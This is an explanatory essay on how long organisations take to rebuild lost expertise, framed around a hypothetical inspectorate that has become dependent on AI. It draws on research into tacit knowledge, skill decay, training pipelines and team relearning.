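# How long lost institutional and technical expertise takes to rebuild

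## What expertise consists of and what it means to rebuild it

Organisations sometimes stop doing a difficult job and later want to start again. For example, a weapons laboratory may stop designing warheads, a ministry may close its software team and buy from contractors, or an intelligence service may let its speakers of a language retire. When the need returns, money and recruits are often not enough, because the people who knew how to do the work have gone and the documents they left are incomplete. Economists, psychologists, sociologists of science and defence planners have studied how long recovery takes and why.

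Public bodies that use AI for oversight could face the same problem. Suppose a safety inspectorate, whose engineers check the technical case for new plants, hands that checking to an AI system. The system is faster, the reviewers retire or move to other jobs, and after some years nobody remains who has done a full review by hand. Then it emerges that the system has been missing a whole class of faults, and the head of the inspectorate has to ask how soon people can do the work again. By this point the inspectorate has become AI dependent, meaning that it can no longer do the task to standard without the AI system.

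The first step in this invented case is real. Graham (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*, reported that Basia Sall, chief data officer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, believes AI is shortening the commission's reviews. A regulator can speed up its reviews without losing its reviewers. It becomes dependent on AI only if its reviewers stop practising, or leave and are not replaced.

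### Explicit and tacit knowledge

When reviewers leave an inspectorate, some of what they knew remains in its manuals, standards and old reports. This is explicit knowledge, which people can write down and pass on in documents, diagrams or files. Tacit knowledge is know-how and judgement that people hold themselves and learn mainly by practice, or by working beside someone who has it. A reviewer uses tacit knowledge when they read a stress calculation and suspect that one assumption is too convenient.

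The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, quoted in Carrigan's *Learning to build the bomb* (2007), define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The qualification in parentheses matters for rebuilding because an organisation with some foresight can record unwritten knowledge before its experts leave, but knowledge that cannot be written down exists only in the people who have it.

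The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, starts from ordinary skills. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and may even have a wrong theory of it. On Polanyi's account, we attend to a whole (staying upright, a familiar face, a disease) by relying on many particulars that we are not attending to, and we know those particulars only through what they contribute. Switching attention to them spoils the performance, as when a batsman looks at his bat and misses the ball. Instruction always leaves a gap that pupils have to close by their own effort. Polanyi also gives professional examples, which are closer to the inspectorate's work. He thought a textbook list of symptoms was useless to medical students until they had learnt to apply it at the bedside, and he wrote that a taxonomist may need many years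 of practice to become expert at classifying new insects.

Dennis points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Polanyi had a political reason to like the idea of tacit knowledge. If scientific judgement was too personal for the state to possess, the state could not sensibly plan science. Polanyi could still be right, but his motive is a reason to want evidence from direct observation.

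In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) followed the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. The device was small, the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and it was easy to tell whether one worked. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed people at all of them. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits and telephone calls or an exchange of staff. Of the twelve transfers of information that Collins traced, four involved somebody moving for a long period. The teacher also needed to have built a laser. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from a person who "had all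 the particulars" but had never made one, and both failed.

In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained what went wrong. Anyone working from the circuit diagram naturally stood the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the lead to the top electrode too long, so its inductance (its opposition to a changing current) was too high and the laser would not lase. Visitors to a laboratory with a working laser had seen the metal frame that raised the capacitor close to the electrode, and they built one too.

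The experts did not always know what mattered either. One source laboratory supplied equations for the electrodes' shape and left the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A British group found the machining impossible. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

Part of this was secrecy. The universities were competing, and some scientists answered a visitor's questions but volunteered nothing. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Collins also concedes that the field probably suited his thesis unusually well, since it was new and little of the skill had become part of anyone's ordinary training. An inspectorate's files come from colleagues who have no motive to hide anything and who write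 for readers in a mature field, so they should be more useful to a newcomer than the early laser papers were, though the laser study gives no basis for estimating how much more.

A later paper helps to sort out the causes. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, lists five sorts of knowledge that pass between scientists by personal contact:

- tricks that the expert conceals, or that a journal has no room to print
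- details the expert does not think to mention and the learner does not know to ask about
- things that a person can show but not describe
- habits that matter although the expert has never noticed that they do
- abilities like speaking grammatically in one's own language, which people exercise without knowing how

An exit interview might well recover the tricks an expert has concealed. It will recover far fewer of the habits nobody has noticed, because people discover those only when they watch the expert work or when something breaks.

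Iran's centrifuge engineers had the materials they needed, but their machines kept destroying themselves until the engineers worked out that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands. The traces of sweat were enough to unbalance a rotor spinning at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more. The rule to wear gloves is easy to state once someone knows it, but the engineers lost a number of centrifuges and, Carrigan estimates, probably weeks of work finding it out. So the lack of a teacher does not necessarily make a job impossible. Dennis similarly judges that weapons programmes in general probably still succeed without tacit knowledge, but that they fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer.

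### Individual skill, numbers and working relations

"The expertise has gone" can describe quite different situations at the inspectorate, and the repairs for them differ too.

The lost expertise may be individual skill. The engineers who stayed on to supervise the AI system still have their qualifications, but they have not done a review themselves for years, and their performance has declined from lack of practice (skill decay). They are still well ahead of beginners in at least one respect, because they know what a finished review looks like and that it can be done. Collins reported that anyone who had already built the simpler type of TEA laser could build another in a few days, whereas problems with the electrodes alone delayed one laboratory by perhaps six months.

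An organisation's stock of qualified people may be too small for its caseload even if each remaining reviewer is as good as ever. The relevant measure is then the time to qualify, which is how long a recruit needs before the organisation lets her do the job unsupervised. In some fields that time is very long and the stock is very small. According to Dennis, the US national laboratories need roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 people at that level.

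Expertise also includes the working relations between people with different specialisms. Psychologists and management researchers use the term transactive memory for a group's shared knowledge of who knows what. *Transactive Memory Systems* (Argote and Ren, 2012) lists three signs of it: members specialise, trust one another's expertise, and coordinate smoothly. It develops as people work together, so it takes time to build, and turnover damages it. Routines hold up better when staff change, because they specify the steps regardless of who performs them. Benjamin Sims, a sociologist of weapons laboratories, uses the related term transactional knowledge for knowing how different specialist groups work together and judge one another's claims.

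Hiring skilled people does not automatically restore this expertise. Argote and Ren imagine a market researcher who is good at writing survey questions but becomes less useful when she joins a new team that expects her to handle sampling as well. They also cite research showing that staff moves between firms had the most effect when whole groups moved together, and a study that found surgeons' results for the same operation differed dramatically depending on the hospital where they performed it.

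*Provider-hospital "fit" and patient outcomes* (Huesch, 2011) examined all 12,983 adult admissions for isolated coronary bypass surgery in Massachusetts's state-regulated hospitals from 2002 through 2004. The particular pairing of surgeon and hospital had its own small effect on practices during the operation, on medication and on where patients went afterwards. For deaths and readmissions, unobserved differences between patients and between hospitals accounted for nearly all the variation. Familiar colleagues seem to matter, but not to be the main factor in every kind of work. They probably matter more in a safety review, where a structural engineer may have to decide how far to trust a seismologist's estimate, than in an operation that follows a fairly standard course. This is a guess that the surgical data can't test.

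### When the clock starts and stops

Rebuild time is the time from the decision to restore a capability until it again meets a stated standard. Choosing a different starting point or standard can change the figure by years.

Collins's later paper gives an example. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University had reported extraordinarily high values for the quality factor of sapphire, a measure of how long a crystal keeps ringing after it is set vibrating. No laboratory in the West could reproduce them. In the summer of 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a Moscow scientist spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high reading. The Glasgow group then spent three weeks trying 20 ways of suspending a crystal the visitor had left behind, until he checked his notebooks and found that it was a poor specimen. He returned with another crystal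 in the summer of 1999, and in mid-June, after a further week of work, they obtained a high value. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

Transferring the skill took 20 years counting from the Russian claims, about a year counting from the first visit, or three weeks counting only the time the two groups spent side by side. The end point depends just as much on what counts as success. The reading of June 1999 was a first success with the expert in the room, but the repeat at Stanford is much better evidence that the skill had been transferred.

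For the inspectorate, measuring rebuilding time from the decision leaves out the period when the AI system was already unreliable and nobody knew. That period may do the most harm, but shortening it depends on monitoring and has little to do with how fast people can learn. Rebuilding also has at least three possible end points. Human engineers might complete their first full review fairly soon. Matching the previous number of reviews a year requires a full staff, and matching their previous quality may take longer still. First output can be a poor guide to later performance. One of Collins's respondents remarked that laboratories seldom demonstrated their big lasers because they worked perhaps one day in five.

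Quality is also the hardest of these to observe. It was easy to tell when a TEA laser worked, because it could make the laboratory wall smoke. Collins told Physics Today that when he later studied early gravitational-wave detectors, he could not tell whether anyone had a working one, because the physicists were arguing about that very question. A safety review is more like the detector than the laser, because a fault that a reviewer misses may not show for years. A "stated standard" for an inspectorate therefore has to include an independent check, such as a set of old cases whose faults are already known.

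### Restoring, building anew and replacing

An organisation restoring a capability can draw on whatever experienced staff, files and equipment it still has. One building a capability for the first time has none of these, and other organisations' documents help it less than one might expect. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had access to all the explicit knowledge from Los Alamos, but their first two tests still fizzled. Dennis, who recounts this, adds that the designers had insisted on novel designs and materials, so the failures are not a clean test of how much documents can help. Restoring a capability also becomes more like building one for the first time as years pass. An inspectorate whose last experienced reviewer left 20 years ago has little besides its own files, so its position is close to Livermore's.

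Replacement means getting the same result by a different method. The polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, once depended on a technician with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine for it, and their staff need only learn to use the machine. Collins counts "turnkey" methods like this among the ordinary ways a difficult procedure becomes routine. The head of the inspectorate could likewise buy a different AI system, or send the reviews to a contractor, and have output again well before any recruit had qualified. That may be the right choice if the problem was a defect in one product, but a new supplier won't solve the problem if nobody on the staff could tell a good review from a bad one.

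### Kinds of evidence

An inspectorate recovering from AI dependence is a new kind of case, so estimates of how long it would take have to draw on similar ones. In laboratory experiments, researchers can control the length of a break and measure how quickly people and small teams lose and regain a skill, but the tasks tend to be short and simple compared with a safety review. Production records from factories and shipyards cover years of real work and can be used to measure organisational forgetting, the loss of accumulated know-how through interruption, turnover or poor records, though they seldom show whose knowledge was lost. Mass departures from public agencies are the closest match to the inspectorate's situation, although whatever drove the staff out usually disrupted the work in other ways too. Case histories of nuclear weapons, government computing and foreign-language expertise follow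 a rebuilding from beginning to end, including budgets and politics, but there are few of them and each has its own peculiarities. Programmes that keep a dormant capability alive are good evidence of what readiness costs, but weaker evidence that a restart would work, unless somebody has had to try one. Trials in which researchers take AI assistance away, or use AI as a tutor, are the most directly relevant to the technology, but they mostly follow individuals over short periods, so they provide some evidence about skill and very little about staff numbers or working relations.

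## Why rebuilding takes years and what sets the pace

Before human reviewers at an inspectorate can take over from a failed AI system and work to standard again, somebody has to notice that the expertise has gone. The inspectorate then has to decide to restore it, find the money, recruit people, train them, and supervise them while they practise on real cases. The different specialists also have to relearn how to work with one another.

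### Which steps can overlap

It can take years to notice that expertise has been lost, before rebuilding even starts. Britain had a gap in submarine design between the end of the Vanguard programme in the late 1980s and the start of the Astute programme in 1992. It paid too little attention to keeping its designers during the gap, and the Ministry of Defence let its own design expertise dwindle until the mid-1990s, mainly because it wanted private firms to take over the work. By 2005 the Astute was three years late and almost $2 billion over the original estimates. RAND's *Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities* lists the lost expertise as one important cause among several.

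Planning methods can also hide a loss of expertise. In the late 1990s, US Air Force planners worked out how much flying a fighter squadron needed by adding up what each pilot needed. The total left out the extra flights that experienced pilots make to supervise new ones. Taylor, Moore and Roll (2000), in *The Air Force Pilot Shortage*, calculated that the experienced share of squadron pilots would settle between 40% and 45% if these extra flights were ignored, but would eventually fall below 25% if they were counted.

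Funding can be slow even after everyone agrees on the problem. The squadrons needed more flying hours, but Taylor and colleagues describe adding them to the Air Force budget as difficult and time-consuming. More money would not have been enough, because squadrons short of engines and spare parts could not fly the hours they already had.

Some of the later steps can overlap. While the budget awaits approval, the remaining reviewers can write a course, collect old cases for trainees to work on, and get back into practice. Trainees can build working relations during supervised practice if they practise in the teams they will join. But a recruit needs the basics before she can practise on real cases, and she can't train anyone else until she has qualified. When few experts remain, the second constraint matters more, because the organisation has to train its staff in successive groups, each training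 the next.

The length of a generation depends on the work. RAND estimates that production skills take roughly three to four years to build, design and engineering skills take many years, and a few technical specialties may take decades. It also cites 11 aircraft programmes that made their first delivery 10 to 40 months after restarting production. A safety review depends more on judgement than on tooling, so I expect its timescale to be closer to that of design than production.

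### How fast a few experts can multiply

A simple model shows how the generations add up. Suppose an organisation still has a share r of the experts it needs. Each expert takes on s trainees for T years, a share c of the trainees qualify, and a share a of the experts leave each year. At the end of one training period, (1−a)^T of the original experts are still there, and s·c new ones have joined for each original. The number of experts has therefore grown by a factor of

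g = (1−a)^T + s·c

and the time to reach full strength is

T · ln(1/r) / ln(g).

In an example with invented figures, an inspectorate has 20% of its experts left, a 70% completion rate for trainees, 8% attrition a year and a four-year training period, though real qualification times vary widely. About 72% of the remaining experts are still there after four years. If each expert takes one trainee, the number of experts grows by a factor g of about 1.42 per training period, so it doubles roughly every eight years.

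| Case | g | Years to full strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One trainee per expert | 1.42 | 18.5 |
| Two trainees per expert | 2.12 | 8.6 |
| One trainee per expert, training cut to two years | 1.55 | 7.4 |
| One trainee per expert, attrition of 15% | 1.22 | 32 |
| One trainee for every two experts | 1.07 | 100 |

Halving the training period helps slightly more here than doubling the number of trainees, so software would be valuable if it did speed up training. The formula also treats growth as continuous, although in practice it comes in batches. With two trainees per expert and a new intake every four years, the inspectorate would be at 90% of full strength in year 8 and would pass 100% only when the next batch qualified in year 12.

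With fewer than about two trainees for every five experts, g drops below 1. Departures then outnumber new experts, and the formula gives a meaningless negative time. An organisation with no experts left has no training programme to expand, so it has to bring in a teacher or learn by trial and error. The formula gives an infinite time for this case, which is too pessimistic, since Iran's centrifuge engineers learned a good deal without a teacher.

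RAND's simulation of submarine designers resembles this model but is more detailed. Its example is a ten-year design job that needs 100 workers at its peak. The workforce can grow by at most 25% a year, and new workers start at half productivity and reach full productivity by their eighth year. An organisation that kept only 10 workers before the job began took 1.7 times as long as one that kept all 100. Keeping 25 workers reduced this to 1.2 times, and keeping 50 led to no measurable delay. The cap on growth very strongly affected the schedule, whereas the speed at which new workers became productive mostly affected cost.

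RAND used data from the two American submarine yards to estimate that letting designers go would add about three years to a 15-year design at Electric Boat and about seven at Newport News, which would have less other design work to keep people employed. These delays are much shorter than 18.5 years, partly because RAND measures only until the design is finished and counts the work of people who are still learning, while the simple model counts only qualified experts. RAND's approach suits an inspectorate where trainees can do useful parts of a review, and the simple model suits one where only a qualified reviewer's signature counts. Neither covers an organisation with nobody left. RAND assumes that enough experienced designers remain to start and lead the work.

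### Why each expert can take only so many trainees

Fighter squadrons are a good example of what happens when each expert has two trainees, or five, as the table might suggest, because the Air Force records flying hours and virtually every training flight has to include an experienced pilot. A new fighter pilot counts as experienced after 500 hours in the aircraft, which normally takes about 32 months.

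Taylor and colleagues calculated what happens as the proportion of novices rises in a squadron that can't increase its total flying hours. With two novices for each experienced pilot, the 32 months become more than 42. With three, they become four years, and each experienced pilot has to fly 34 hours a month, twice the squadron average, which means more than 24 flights in about 20 flying days.

So T rises along with s. If doubling the trainees in the worked example also lengthened training by a third, as it does in the squadron with two novices per experienced pilot, the inspectorate would need about 12 years instead of 8.6. If the completion rate also fell from 70% to 50%, it would need more than 17 years, only slightly less than with one trainee each. The fall to 50% is a guess, but stretching out training probably lowers its quality. Taylor and colleagues point out that new pilots who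 fly too rarely spend some of their flights regaining lost skills, so 500 hours spread over four years may produce a weaker pilot.

They also describe how "inexperience feeds on itself". Slower training leaves a squadron with fewer experienced pilots, which slows training further. In response, the Air Force in 1999 set the intake of new fighter pilots at 330 a year, below the 370 it needed to sustain the force, even though it was in its largest peacetime pilot shortage. It sent 30 of them to Guard and Reserve units, where more than 95% of pilots were experienced.

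According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Many Aircrew?*, squadrons have to maintain a ratio of 45% new aviators to 55% experienced, or about 0.8 trainees per expert. At that ratio, the inspectorate in the worked example would need about 25 years. The Mitchell Institute (2025), an airpower think tank, reported that the Air Force still lacked the capacity to train the pilots it needed and enough fighter aircraft to absorb them.

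An inspectorate can train people more easily than a squadron in some ways, because reviewers don't need a scarce aircraft to practise and several trainees can work through the same old case at once. The experts' time limits the training, since they will also be the only people who can handle live cases.

Choosing teachers carefully may help. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) presents an economic model in which novices pick up tacit knowledge by working beside experts, and the most knowledgeable experts each teach several novices. In the model, growth rises when more novices learn from the best experts. Automating entry-level work can slow growth, even if no entry-level jobs are lost, if it moves novices away from those experts. This suggests that an inspectorate might do better to give its best reviewers several trainees each than to divide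 trainees equally among all reviewers, though the model is theoretical and does not establish how many trainees one reviewer could handle.

### Brooks's law

Brooks's law, a standard warning among software engineers, holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. It matters for rebuilding expertise because managers under pressure often want to hire many people at once. Fred Brooks published the law in 1975, drawing on his time managing IBM's OS/360 operating system, where, according to Wikipedia's *The Mythical Man-Month*, he had mistakenly added workers to a project that was falling behind. He called the law an outrageous oversimplification, in a passage quoted in akos.ma's *Adding manpower*, but his underlying point was that some tasks must be done in sequence, however many people are available.

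Newcomers also take up other people's time, because they need information about the project that only the people already working on it have (Shape of Code, *How to avoid being a victim of Brooks’ law*, 2014). Teaching them reduces output now and raises it later. For an inspectorate with a backlog due in six months, a large intake would probably make things worse, although over ten years it could easily add more output than the teaching took away.

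The statistical evidence addresses a slightly different question, the effect of team size. Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, analysed 201 open-source projects with more than 100,000 developers. Holding the pattern of collaboration constant, a team twice as large had 22% to 30% less output per member. Its total output was still about 40% to 56% higher, so the finding supports diminishing returns but does not show that extra people slow a project down. The study also counted anyone who had contributed within a 42-week window as a team member, so occasional volunteers may account for part of the drop in output per member.

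Researchers have disagreed even about the direction of the effect. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) argued that larger open-source teams can produce more per member. Gote and colleagues think such results can arise when a sample contains mostly small projects and the analysis ignores how developers collaborate. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) repeated their central analyses with four different software tools and found a negative relationship between team size and productivity with all of them. But in Gote and colleagues' simplest models, size alone accounted for at most about a tenth of the variation in productivity.

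*A fourth explanation to Brooks' Law* (2019) adds a psychological reason for the law, that groups have to develop before they work well together. The paper is a theoretical argument and calls for measurements. If it is right, an inspectorate that adds a few people to its teams every month may keep disrupting that development, and would do better to recruit in occasional cohorts.

### Hiring experts from outside

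An organisation can skip part of the training by hiring people who are already qualified. In the worked example with one trainee per expert, doubling the number of remaining experts by hiring from outside would raise the inspectorate from 20% to 40% of full strength and cut the time to full strength from 18.5 years to about 10.5. This assumes that the new hires can work and teach at full capacity from the first day.

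Organizations probably can't avoid the wait by hiring experienced people from outside. *Paying More to Get Less* (Bidwell, 2011) studied personnel records from 2003 to 2009 at the US investment banking arm of a financial company. Workers promoted from inside performed better for their first two years than people hired into similar jobs from outside. The outside hires had more experience and education and initially cost about 18% more, but they were more likely to leave.

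Even so, hiring experts looks worthwhile for a badly depleted inspectorate, which has few people to promote. If its training stopped for two years while the new experts settled in, and 8% of all experts still left each year, it would reach full strength in about 14.5 years, four years sooner than without the hires.

How well experts perform after changing employers depends partly on where they go and with whom. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, followed star security analysts who changed employers. On average, their performance fell immediately and stayed lower for at least five years. The fall was steepest for those who moved alone or to a firm with weaker capabilities, while those who moved with teammates or to a stronger firm had no significant decline. This fits the research Argote and Ren cite on groups moving between firms. A depleted inspectorate is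 a weaker employer, so it should try to hire whole teams.

Borrowing people is another possibility. When the Astute programme ran into trouble, Electric Boat supplied staff and services to help the British design team finish its drawings.

Both methods depend on someone else having already trained the experts. The major American airlines long relied on the armed forces for pilots. Taylor and colleagues report that as this supply shrank, the military share of the airlines' new hires fell from over 90% to under 50% in little more than a decade. Meanwhile, the Air Force was losing three pilots for every two it trained. If several inspectorates had come to depend on the same AI system, they would all be looking for reviewers at the same time, and few other employers would have been training any.

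## Experiments on how people and teams lose and regain skills

An inspectorate that depends on AI may still employ people who used to do full reviews, and others may have retired only recently. These people should need less training than new recruits, but how much less depends on how much skill they have lost and how quickly they regain it. Psychologists have run experiments on both questions for more than a century.

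### How quickly skills fade

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis, pools 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills with a physical component, such as inserting a breathing tube or putting a golf ball. People who stopped using such a skill took about 6.5 months to lose half of what they had gained in training if researchers scored accuracy, 13 months if they scored speed, and 11 months if they scored a mixture of the two.

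These figures come from *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), the dissertation behind the review. It reports changes in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. Training raised accuracy by 1.49 standard deviations on average. The fitted loss after t months without regular use was about 0.25 + 0.078t standard deviations, which reaches half the gain from training after a little over six months. A loss of one standard deviation would take someone from the 90th percentile of newly trained people to about the 61st.

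| Time without regular use | Gain left: accuracy | Gain left: speed | Gain left: mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 68% | 83% | 69% |
| 6 months | 52% | 72% | 61% |
| 12 months | 20% | 52% | 46% |
| 24 months | none | 12% | 16% |

The later rows are much less reliable than the earlier ones. Nearly half of the gaps in Tatel's data were shorter than a week, and only 14 of 493 were longer than a year. The straight line also can't hold for long, because it would put trained people below complete beginners on accuracy after about 16 months. Even within its range, gap length accounted for only about 14% of the variation between studies in accuracy and 5% in speed. The half-loss times are averages over very different tasks, so they poorly predict loss in any particular job.

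Before Tatel's analysis, the best-known estimate came from a 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, which used 189 data points from 53 articles. Tatel reports its estimate of the loss after more than a year without practice as 1.4 standard deviations in one place and 1.27 in another. The 1.27 figure is based on three data points. Tatel's own trend line predicts a loss in accuracy of 1.18 standard deviations after 12 months, so the two analyses roughly agree about long gaps.

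The analyses disagree about short breaks from practice. The 1998 analysis found a loss of about one standard deviation within a week, but it included tasks like memorising nonsense syllables. When Tatel repeated it with only physical skills from studies of the same period, accuracy fell by 0.13 standard deviations within a week.

A safety review involves hardly any physical skill, so the skills it requires may fade faster. In the 1998 analysis, performance fell by 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 results from training relevant to workplaces, found the greatest loss on tasks with moderate cognitive demands and minimal physical ones. Its average loss was 0.38 standard deviations, though according to Tatel none of its gaps exceeded 180 days.

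On the other hand, both that study and Tatel's found that people retained complex tasks better than simple ones. Tatel also found that people retained real-world tasks better than laboratory ones, but the real-world tasks were more complex, so it is hard to tell which property mattered. A safety review is a complex, real-world cognitive task, and these studies don't settle whether skill at it would fade faster or slower than average.

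The evidence on how to slow the loss is better. In Tatel's data, accuracy declined less when people had occasional chances to perform the task during the gap. Arthur, Day and colleagues (2007), in *Decay, Transfer, and the Reacquisition of a Complex Skill*, trained 192 people for about 17 hours on a naval warfare simulation and tested them after eight weeks without practice. Those who had spaced out their practice retained more than those who had trained in long blocks. Watching video clips of good and bad play during the gap helped people adapt to unfamiliar situations afterwards.

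### Why relearning is faster than learning

Someone who fails a test after a long break may still be far ahead of a beginner. Researchers measure this advantage as relearning savings, the share of the original learning time that a person saves when learning something again. If a task took ten hours to learn and four to relearn, the saving is 60%. The measure goes back to the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in the 1880s memorised lists of nonsense syllables and later relearned them.

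Early researchers often studied the loss and relearning of skills by experimenting on themselves. Tatel describes a psychologist, Swift, who practised typing for 50 days, stopped for a little over two years, and then retrained for 11 days. Another investigator, Hill, learned to type over five months of daily practice and tested his relearning after 25 years and again after 50, when he was over 80. In these studies, people were worse when they resumed than when they had stopped, but they regained their skill in less time than they had taken to acquire it.

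*Two case studies of very long-term retention* (Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues, 2021) reports two more cases in which the subjects were co-authors. Denis Cousineau had spent 74 one-hour sessions in the late 1990s searching computer displays for unfamiliar symbols. After 22 years without practice, he began at about the speed he had reached in his 12th search session and soon approached his old best. Richard Atkinson relearned words from lists he had memorised for his doctoral research 67 years earlier. He averaged 2.9 correct answers when the words were in their original order and 1.6 when they were scrambled, although he did not recognise them as words from his dissertation. Maxcey and colleagues call Atkinson's result only suggestive, since it comes from one person and could be chance.

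The best evidence on retention over decades comes from *Semantic memory content in permastore* (1984), in which the psychologist Harry Bahrick tested 733 people who had last studied Spanish at school up to 50 years before. Their knowledge declined for three to six years, then remained stable for up to 30 years before falling again. How much they kept depended on the level they had reached and their grades. Most had practised so little after their studies that practice made no detectable difference. The final fall may have more to do with age than forgetting. Conway, Cohen and Stanhope make this point about a similar decline in memory for names and faces, which appeared when the subjects were in their late sixties.

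The Spanish results probably differ from the finding that an average skill is gone in one to two and a half years partly because a language course lasts far longer than most laboratory training. The tests also differ. Recognising a Spanish word is easier than producing one, and neither shows that someone could hold a conversation. A reviewer with 15 years' experience is closer to the advanced language student than to the laboratory novice, so she would probably keep a good deal of her skill for decades. She would then be quicker to retrain, but still not ready to sign off a review on her first day back.

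Savings like these could shorten rebuilding considerably. The inspectorate in the worked example has 20% of its experts left and assigns one trainee to each. If it also had one lapsed reviewer for every remaining expert, and a year of refresher training brought them all back to standard, it would reach full strength in about 12.5 years instead of 18.5. This assumes that during that year it trains no recruits and 8% of the reviewers leave. The one year of refresher training is a guess, because none of these experiments measured relearning in a job that takes years to learn.

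Fast relearning also makes skill loss harder to measure. If a researcher asks someone to putt ten golf balls after a long break and reports only the average, improvement on the later putts makes the loss look smaller than it was on the first. In 378 of Tatel's 1,352 results, people did better after the gap than at the end of training, and in 122 of those the gap was longer than a week. Some subjects may have practised in the meantime or traded speed for accuracy, but Tatel thinks that relearning during the test is one likely reason and that the published rates of loss may be too low.

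The harm done by a poor first attempt after a break depends on the task. A cyclist can wobble for a minute without doing harm, but poor chest compressions in the first minute of resuscitation can be fatal. An inspectorate can start its returning reviewers on an old case with known faults, which would be much safer than a live one.

### How teams lose and regain skill

Researchers have run few experiments on teams. In *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition* (2024), Arthur, Naber and colleagues searched the literature from 2012 to mid-2024 and found 67 papers on the decay of individual skill but only three on the decay of team skill. For their experiment, they put 81 students into 27 teams of three and trained them on a computer simulation of an explosion on an oil rig. In each team, one member controlled the rig workers, one the helicopters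 and one the boats. Each team had ten minutes to rescue survivors and shut off oil valves, and could score up to 600 points. Each student also played alone, controlling all three groups.

Training took five hours over two days. The students then went without practice for 73 days on average before returning for a two-hour session, in which they alternated between playing alone and playing as a team.

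| | End of training | First attempt after the gap | Third attempt after the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individuals | 141 | 86 | 162 |
| Teams | 279 | 211 | 299 |

Individuals lost about 40% of their gain and teams about 25%, but both had passed their old level by the end of the session. Relearning took much less time than the original five hours of training. However, the students were probably still improving when that training stopped, so they had not reached a peak that would be hard to regain.

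The order of play after the gap made a big difference to team scores. Teams that played together first scored 93 points less than at the end of training, while those whose members each played alone first scored only 35 points less. Individual scores fell by about 54 points in either order, so ten extra minutes of play are unlikely to explain the result. Arthur and colleagues suggest that a student playing alone has to relearn every role, including those of teammates, but practises only one when playing in a team.

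The individual practice came after the gap, so it sped up the teams' recovery but did not prevent their skill from fading during the gap. Arthur and colleagues did not set out to test this effect, and they say that others need to replicate it. Only ten teams played in the team-first order, and the members had no contact outside the laboratory. Still, individual practice is easy enough to try on this evidence. For example, each member of a review team could work through an old case alone before the team takes on its first live case.

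One person can't do every part of a real safety review, and a structural engineer can't quickly become a seismologist, but she may not need to. Arthur and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who watched demonstrations of their teammates' jobs developed as good a shared understanding of the task as those who practised the jobs.

Scores on the oil-rig task are also a poor measure of how well the members worked together. Arthur and colleagues describe a separate series of experiments on three-person crews controlling a drone, in which coordination declined after ten weeks or less without practice but soon recovered. Differences in how the members interacted accounted for more of the loss in performance than differences in individual competence. If that holds for reviewers, refreshing each person's skills separately would not reverse an important part of the loss.

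### Experienced pilots who supervise automation

Most of these experiments used people who had only just learned the task and then stopped doing it altogether. Airline pilots are a closer match for reviewers who have spent years supervising an AI system, because they are highly experienced and still working, but computers now do much of what they used to do by hand.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. In a simulator, the pilots flew with different amounts of automation, navigated by radio beacons without the flight computer, and dealt with three instrument failures after the experimenters secretly disabled the automatic warnings.

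The pilots' physical control of the aircraft was mostly sound, although only two of the 16 ever practised flying with neither the autopilot nor the display that shows them which way to steer. During arrivals flown this way, they strayed significantly from the assigned course once in 48 opportunities.

They had much more trouble keeping track of the flight. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which they should abandon a landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the permitted minimum. Only one pilot completed the navigation exercise without a significant error. The more serious mistakes came from failing to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next. All but one pilot tuned the beacon equipment correctly, and all but one reached the beacon.

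The instrument failures most closely resemble the problem an inspectorate faces, because the pilots had to notice that something was wrong and find out what. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots mentioned it, but only 11 checked it against the others and 12 drifted off their altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times.

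Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they can't show that these skills had declined. The pilots might never have been good at diagnosing rare failures. Some loss is likely, though, because all 16 said they had practised beacon navigation considerably in their early training and never practised it now. Casner and colleagues also describe a 1971 experiment that did have a baseline. Its researchers trained pilots to proficiency and tested them after four months without flying. The pilots' physical control held up well, but their ability to remember procedures, track position and recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly.

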